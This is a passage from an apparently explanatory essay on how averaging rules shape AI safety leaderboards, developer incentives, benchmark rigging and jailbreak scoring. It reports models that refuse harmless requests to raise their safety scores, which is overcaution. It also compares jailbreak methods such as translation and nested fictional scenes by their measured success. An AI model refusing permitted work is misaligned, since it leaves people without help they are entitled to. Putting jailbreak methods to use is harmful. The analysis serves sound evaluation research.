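| Huang and colleagues, harmonic to arithmetic mean | 4 of 325 | 1% |
| Huang and colleagues, harmonic mean to minimum | 31 of 325 | 10% |
| Kim and colleagues, cultural part, average to worst category | 10 of 66 | 15% |
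| Kim and colleagues, general part, either judge to both judges | 16 of 66 | 24% |
| Zhang, one wording to another | 0.8 of 15 | 6% |
| Zhang, wording and judge model | 2 of 15 | 13% |

The judge's instructions may matter more than which mean an evaluator uses. Switching from a mean to the worst case has a larger effect than switching between means, about as large as that of changing the judge.

### When to expect a flip

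A simple approximation shows why the means usually agree. If a model's task scores have an average of m and a variance of s², and don't vary too widely, the power mean with exponent r is about

$$M_r\approx m-\frac{(1-r)\,s^2}{2m}.$$

The second term is a penalty for unevenness. It is zero for the arithmetic mean, s²/(2m) for the geometric mean and s²/m for the harmonic mean. Two models switch places in the ranking only if their penalties differ by more than their averages do.

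In the running example, the harmonic mean's penalty is about 3.2 points for A, 1.3 for C and almost nothing for B. On the arithmetic mean, A leads B by 1.5 points and C leads B by 1.25, so under the harmonic mean A falls clearly behind B and C falls just behind it. The geometric mean's penalty is only half as large, so C stays ahead of B, as the exact scores confirm.

For the earlier model with scores of 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.95, the harmonic mean is only 0.03 percentage points below the average. Switching to it would put the model behind a rival with four equal scores only if the rival's average were less than 0.03 points lower. The model's minimum is three points below its average. Switching between the two means is therefore likely to change the ranking only when the averages are close and at least one model's scores are very uneven, while switching to the minimum can reverse a lead of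 several points.

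## What each rule rewards in developers and attackers

Developers who know how an evaluator will calculate a score can work to improve that score, so the aggregation function can affect which failures they fix first and which they leave unfixed.

### The reward for one more point

For a power mean, the reward for a small improvement on task i is the derivative of the overall score with respect to that task's score:

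$$\frac{\partial M_r}{\partial x_i}=\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{M_r}{x_i}\right)^{1-r}.$$

This comes to 1/n for the arithmetic mean, M/(n xᵢ) for the geometric mean and M²/(n xᵢ²) for the harmonic mean, where M is the model's current score under the same rule. For the minimum, the reward is 1 on the worst task and 0 on all the others. For model A, which scores 0.99 on task 1 and 0.60 on task 4, a small improvement earns the following amount per point gained:

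| Rule | On task 4 | On task 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Geometric mean | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Minimum | 1 | 0 |

People who rank countries know this effect well. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) points out that a geometric mean gives a country more incentive to work on its low scores, and that countries with low scores therefore prefer an arithmetic one. Caperna, in *Step 6 Aggregation*, a set of training slides from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives the example of a country with scores of 10 for food, 8.6 for drinking water and 1.4 for sanitation. One more point on either water or sanitation raises the arithmetic mean by 5%. The geometric mean rises by 3.7% for water and 19.7% for sanitation. (The slides' own percentages differ slightly because they start from rounded means.)

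### What the next point costs

A developer will also compare how much effort each improvement takes. Under an arithmetic mean with equal weights, it is best to improve whichever task takes the least effort per point. The other means favour improving a weak task, unless a point there takes too much more effort than a point elsewhere.

Model C scores 0.96, 0.95 and 0.94 on tasks 1 to 3 and 0.70 on task 4. Suppose a point on task 4 takes 1.6 times as much work as a point on any other task. It raises the geometric mean only about 1.4 times as much, so C's developer would do better to work on tasks 1 to 3. It raises the harmonic mean at least 1.8 times as much, so under that rule task 4 is the better choice. If a point on task 4 took three times as much work, tasks 1 to 3 would be the better choice under the harmonic mean too.

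Under the arithmetic mean, a developer can't keep raising the score while neglecting a weak task, because scores on the strong tasks eventually reach their maximum. Model A can gain only four more points in total on tasks 1 to 3, which would add one point to its mean. Raising that mean from 0.89 to 0.95 therefore requires improving task 4, however difficult that is. The risk that a developer neglects the weak task is greater when the other tasks still have many easily fixed failures, or when one extra point is enough to overtake a rival.

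The minimum has the opposite fault. A's developer could let the scores on tasks 1 to 3 fall to 0.61 without lowering the model's overall score.

It is hard to observe whether real developers respond to rankings this way. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) models developers as investors who divide their spending among capabilities to win more head-to-head comparisons. If win probabilities follow a logistic curve, the same improvement raises a model's win rate about five times as much in a category where it wins half its comparisons as in one where it wins 95% or 5%.

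In one worked example, each of two developers is four times as productive at one capability as at the other. Each ends up investing only in its own speciality, because money spent on the other capability would return only half of what was spent.

In their data from LM Arena, a leaderboard based on users' preferences between models, developers improve more in the categories where they lag behind competitors, while keeping some of their particular strengths. That fits with developers responding to competition. But catching up may be easier than leading, and chance errors in the ratings would also make laggards appear to improve. The data also concern capability, and safety may be different.

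### Failures beyond the cutoff

A quantile gives developers no reason to make the worst failures less severe. Model E's 95th percentile of harm is 4, and its five worst responses are rated 8, 9, 9, 10 and 10. If its developer reduced all five ratings to 5, the percentile would still be 4. Bringing one of them below 4 could lower the percentile, but so could fixing the mild response rated 4, which is probably easier.

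The average of the worst 5% would fall from 9.2 to 5 after the same reduction. Lowering one rating in the tail by a point reduces this average by 0.2, but reduces the mean of all 100 responses by 0.01. However, a decrease in one tail rating can still fully offset an increase in another. For example, reducing one rating from 8 to 6 offsets raising another from 8 to 10.

*Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management* (2017) describes an earlier theoretical result about investors who must keep a quantile of their losses below a limit. When such an investor suffers a large loss, it is larger than it would have been without the limit. The investor accepts bigger losses in the worst outcomes, where they don't affect the quantile, in exchange for smaller losses in some other outcomes.

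*Risk, utility and sensitivity to large losses* (2024) recounts that the Basel III accord on bank regulation replaced the quantile with a tail average for market risk because regulators found that the quantile failed to capture tail risk.

*Optimizing S-shaped utility* argues that the tail average also fails to restrain traders who actively seek extreme risks. A harm scale that stops at 10 limits how far a developer could exploit this, but it can't distinguish a terrible response from a catastrophic one.

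### Training against a tail target

A developer can also limit the tail during training. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) do this in *Beyond Average Safety* for *fine-tuning*, the further training that adapts a finished model to a new task and can weaken its safety. For each response in a set of safe responses, they measure the damage Δᵢ, the drop in the response's log-probability after fine-tuning.

A limit on average damage can hide severe damage to a few examples. With a limit of 0.1, for instance, 5% of the examples could each have damage of 2, which makes those safe responses about seven times less likely, provided the rest didn't change. Entesari and Fazlyab instead limit the share of examples whose damage exceeds a threshold τ:

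$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\{\Delta_i>\tau\}\le\alpha.$$

In the main experiments, τ is 0.1 and α is 5%, which limits the 95th percentile of damage. On its own, this limit would have the quantile's weakness.

But training needs a function that changes gradually, so Entesari and Fazlyab replace the yes-or-no count with a ramp, max(1 + β(Δᵢ − τ), 0), with β set to 10. At these settings the ramp reduces to 10Δᵢ for examples that got worse and zero for those that got better. In practice, they therefore limit an average in which improvements on some examples can't offset damage to others. That average can be no higher than 0.005, a very strict limit.

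At each step, the method follows the ordinary training direction if that respects the limit. Otherwise it makes the smallest correction that does.

Entesari and Fazlyab fine-tuned three open models on three tasks, using 1,000 examples of which half were harmful. A classifier then estimated the probability of harm in each model's responses to 700 new harmful prompts. The table gives quantiles of that probability for Qwen-3.5-4B, with SafeLoRA, a method that corrects the model after fine-tuning, for comparison:

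| Task and method | Median | 90th percentile | 95th | 99th | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, before fine-tuning | 0.296 | 0.738 | 0.867 | 0.961 | 94.0% |
| Sentiment, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.446 | 0.890 | 0.947 | 0.992 | 97.3% |
| Sentiment, SafeLoRA | 0.298 | 0.721 | 0.840 | 0.970 | 95.2% |
| Sentiment, tail limit | 0.272 | 0.726 | 0.827 | 0.947 | 95.7% |
| Maths, before fine-tuning | 0.296 | 0.738 | 0.867 | 0.961 | 17.0% |
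| Maths, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.558 | 0.945 | 0.979 | 1.000 | 63.3% |
| Maths, SafeLoRA | 0.307 | 0.720 | 0.826 | 0.947 | 13.5% |
| Maths, tail limit | 0.284 | 0.780 | 0.876 | 0.977 | 26.7% |

On the sentiment task, the tail limit kept harm at or below its earlier level at every quantile shown, with a small loss of accuracy. On maths, SafeLoRA had less harm at the three upper quantiles but left the model worse at maths than before. The model with the tail limit learned some maths, but only about a fifth as much as the one with ordinary fine-tuning.

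Looking at several quantiles helps because the tail can get worse while the share of harmful responses hardly changes, as happened with the larger Qwen-3.5-9B. After fine-tuning, about 54% of its responses had a harm probability above 0.4 on all three tasks, almost the same as before. But the 90th percentile rose from 0.781 to between 0.82 and 0.86.

The method clearly protects safety better than ordinary fine-tuning. It is less clear whether the focus on the tail is responsible, since none of the seven other defences in the comparison is the same method with a limit on the plain average. When Entesari and Fazlyab tried different settings on the sentiment task, β = 1 gave the lowest 99th percentile, 0.902. At that setting, the limit works like a plain average for every example that hasn't improved by more than 0.9, and it requires a large average improvement. The strictness of the limit may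 therefore matter more than its shape. The method also roughly doubles the time per training step.

### Rigging a leaderboard

A developer can also raise a model's score without making it better in general, by training it on the test questions. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many test sets a developer would have to train on to reach first place. For each model on a leaderboard, they assumed that training on a test set would raise the model's score on that set to 100% and change nothing else.

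They did this for MMLU (22 models, 57 subjects) and BIG-Bench Hard (4,507 models, 24 reasoning tasks). The middle columns of the table give the median number of test sets a model would need. *Pairwise majority* puts a model first if it does at least as well as each rival on half or more of the tasks.

| Rule | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard | BIG-Bench Hard models that could win with ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
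| Arithmetic mean | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) | 19.3% |
| Median | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) | 15.5% |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) | 6.2% |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) | 3.4% |

The mean win rate is the hardest to rig because it ignores the size of a win. Suppose the leader scores 75% on each of 24 tasks and beats 95% of the other models on each, while a mediocre model scores 50% and beats half of them. The mediocre model's developer can train it to a perfect score on some of the tasks. Under the arithmetic mean, each of those tasks puts it 25 points ahead of the leader, offsetting a 25-point deficit on another, so training on 12 tasks is enough to tie. Under the mean win rate, a perfect score puts it only 5 points ahead, and each remaining task leaves it 45 points behind, so the developer has to train on 22 tasks to catch up.

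Under the median and pairwise majority, perfect scores on about half the tasks are always enough for a model to do well overall, because neither rule depends on how badly it does on the rest.

The choice of tasks also matters more under the arithmetic mean than under the mean win rate. On MMLU, a developer who picks the subjects with the most room for improvement typically needs about 43% fewer subjects under the arithmetic mean than one who gets an average gain from each. Under the mean win rate, the reduction is about 10%.

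The mean win rate's advantage in resisting rigging is smaller among the models closest to the top, whose developers have the most to gain by cheating. With only five tasks, 0.98% of the BIG-Bench Hard models could reach first place under the arithmetic mean, compared with 0.49% under the mean win rate and 0.33% under pairwise majority. The mean win rate also makes the order of two models depend on which others are in the table, so resistance to rigging isn't enough reason to adopt it.

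Gordienko and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions favour the cheating developer, because training on leaked questions may raise scores only partly and can harm performance elsewhere. Both benchmarks also measure capability rather than safety.

They didn't test the minimum, but to rig it a developer would have to train on every task where the model scores below the leader's lowest score. In the running example, model A would need training only on task 4 to overtake B. A model with 0.80 on every task would need training on all four, although two would be enough to win under the arithmetic mean. The minimum is therefore easier to rig for a model with one weak task than for one that is mediocre on every task.

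Keeping test prompts secret helps protect against gaming under any aggregation rule. MLCommons keeps the 12,000 official AILuminate prompts in each language secret and doesn't tell developers which ones their systems failed. It publishes a separate set of 12,000 practice prompts and asks developers not to train on them. A system should score similarly on both sets, so a much better score on the practice prompts would suggest that its developer had ignored the request.

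### Refusing everything

Hiding the test prompts can't stop a developer from making a model refuse more. A model that refuses every request gives no unsafe responses, so its safety score is 1 on every task. All the means, the minimum and every quantile are then also 1, and the at-least-once failure rate is zero. No model can score better, so no choice of rule can remove the advantage of refusing as long as evaluators measure only safety.

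AILuminate doesn't measure whether a system is useful. In its FAQ about the benchmark, MLCommons says that a system with no hazardous and no useful output is "certainly possible, but we believe it is an outlier".

That is probably true of total refusal, since nobody would want such a chatbot, but it is less reassuring about a model that refuses everything on one awkward subject. If model A refused every request in task 4, its score would rise by 10 points under the arithmetic mean, 12 under the geometric mean, 14 under the harmonic mean and 38 under the minimum. The rules that most encourage a developer to repair a weak task therefore also most reward refusing everything in it.

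Some models get good results partly by refusing requests. *UniSAFE* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that handle both text and images, found that GPT-5 had a higher share of non-harmful results than Gemini 2.5 on all tasks, but most of GPT-5's were refusals. Many of those refusals may have been appropriate, because the prompts were unsafe. Evaluators can only tell whether a model refuses too much by also sending it harmless requests.

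The evidence from harmless requests is mixed. *SSP-Bench* (2026) found that models with higher safety scores tended to refuse more harmless questions close to a sensitive subject (correlation 0.836). Models in the Qwen 3.5 family scored 98% to 99% on safety but answered only 78% to 84% of the harmless questions. Needless refusals were concentrated in certain subjects, with average rates of 16.3% on hate and discrimination and 3.3% on illegal activities.

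*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found no such relationship among 72 models giving instructions to a robot carer. The correlation between how often they carried out harmful instructions and how often they refused harmless ones was −0.099, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The models with the fewest violations didn't refuse unusually often, so a good safety score need not come from blanket refusal. But within families of models that were consistently safe, the more cautious versions tended to refuse more harmless instructions. The two studies' results may differ partly because harmless questions close to a sensitive subject are easier to mistake for harmful ones than ordinary instructions to a robot are.

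Ranking models by how often they refuse makes the problem worse. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on biological research prompts and scored them on *Youden's J*, the share of harmful requests a model refuses minus the share of legitimate ones it refuses. A model that refuses everything scores zero, as does one that refuses at random. Kimi K2.6 refused most often but had a J close to zero. Grok 4.20 refused about half as often as Claude Opus 4.7 and had a higher J. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) also warns that measuring only refusals or only unsafe output makes it hard to tell a model that judges requests well from one that is safe because it refuses too much.

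### What attackers gain

The aggregation rule also affects which methods attackers have reason to prefer. If an evaluator scores an attack by its average success over prompts, each additional prompt it works on raises the score by the same amount, however harmful or trivial the request. Attackers therefore score highly by succeeding on many prompts, and they can do this with the least effort by targeting the easiest ones.

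An at-least-once count rewards volume and variety. If prompt i succeeds with probability pᵢ on each independent try, one more try after the first K raises the rate by the average of

$$p_i(1-p_i)^K.$$

After ten tries, an eleventh raises the chance of at least one success by only 0.05 percentage points for a prompt that works half the time, but by 0.9 points for one that works 1% of the time. More repetition therefore helps mainly with prompts that rarely work.

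Adding a different kind of attack can help an attacker much more than adding a stronger one that breaks the same prompts. Suppose the attacker's first method works on 50% of prompts. A second method that works on 45% adds nothing if the first already breaks all of those prompts, but one that works on only 30% raises the total to 80% if the first breaks none of them.

If an attack has to succeed on every target model, the rule rewards attackers for finding attacks that transfer, meaning they also work on models they weren't designed for. An attacker gains nothing by perfecting an attack against one model while it still fails on another.

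Researchers who publish attacks have a further incentive, because a more lenient way of counting makes their method look stronger. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* tested eight attacks on three open models with 50 requests each, using three ways of deciding whether an attack had succeeded. Keyword matching counts any response without a standard refusal phrase as a success. The other two are a trained classifier and a Qwen3 judge model that follows the StrongREJECT instructions. Three of the attacks show how much the choice matters:

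| Attack | Keyword matching | Classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| DeepInception (nested fictional scenes) | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive rewording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Translation ranks first of the eight attacks under keyword matching and last under the Qwen3 judge. In one set of 50 final responses, 31 only translated the request back into English. Keyword matching counts these as successes because they contain no refusal phrase, but they don't help anyone do harm. Keyword matching gives all three attacks their highest success rates, but the inventor of persuasive rewording would still have a reason to prefer the Qwen3 judge, because that attack ranks first under it.

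Authors can also choose how many tries each attack gets. On Vicuna, one of the three models, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request led DeepInception by 32 points when it could collect up to 25 responses per request and DeepInception could collect only one. When each could collect five, the rewriting attack trailed by 50 points. The second test also allowed the rewriting attack fewer separate searches, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

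Chouldechova and colleagues discuss an earlier finding that measured attack success rates fall as responses get longer. They suspect a fault in the judge, since extra text at the end rarely makes a harmful answer harmless. An author could therefore raise an attack's score by cutting responses short.

Developers who test their own models have an incentive to make attacks look less successful. They can lower the measured success rate by allowing only one try, choosing a judge that misses more harm, or leaving out the strongest attacks.
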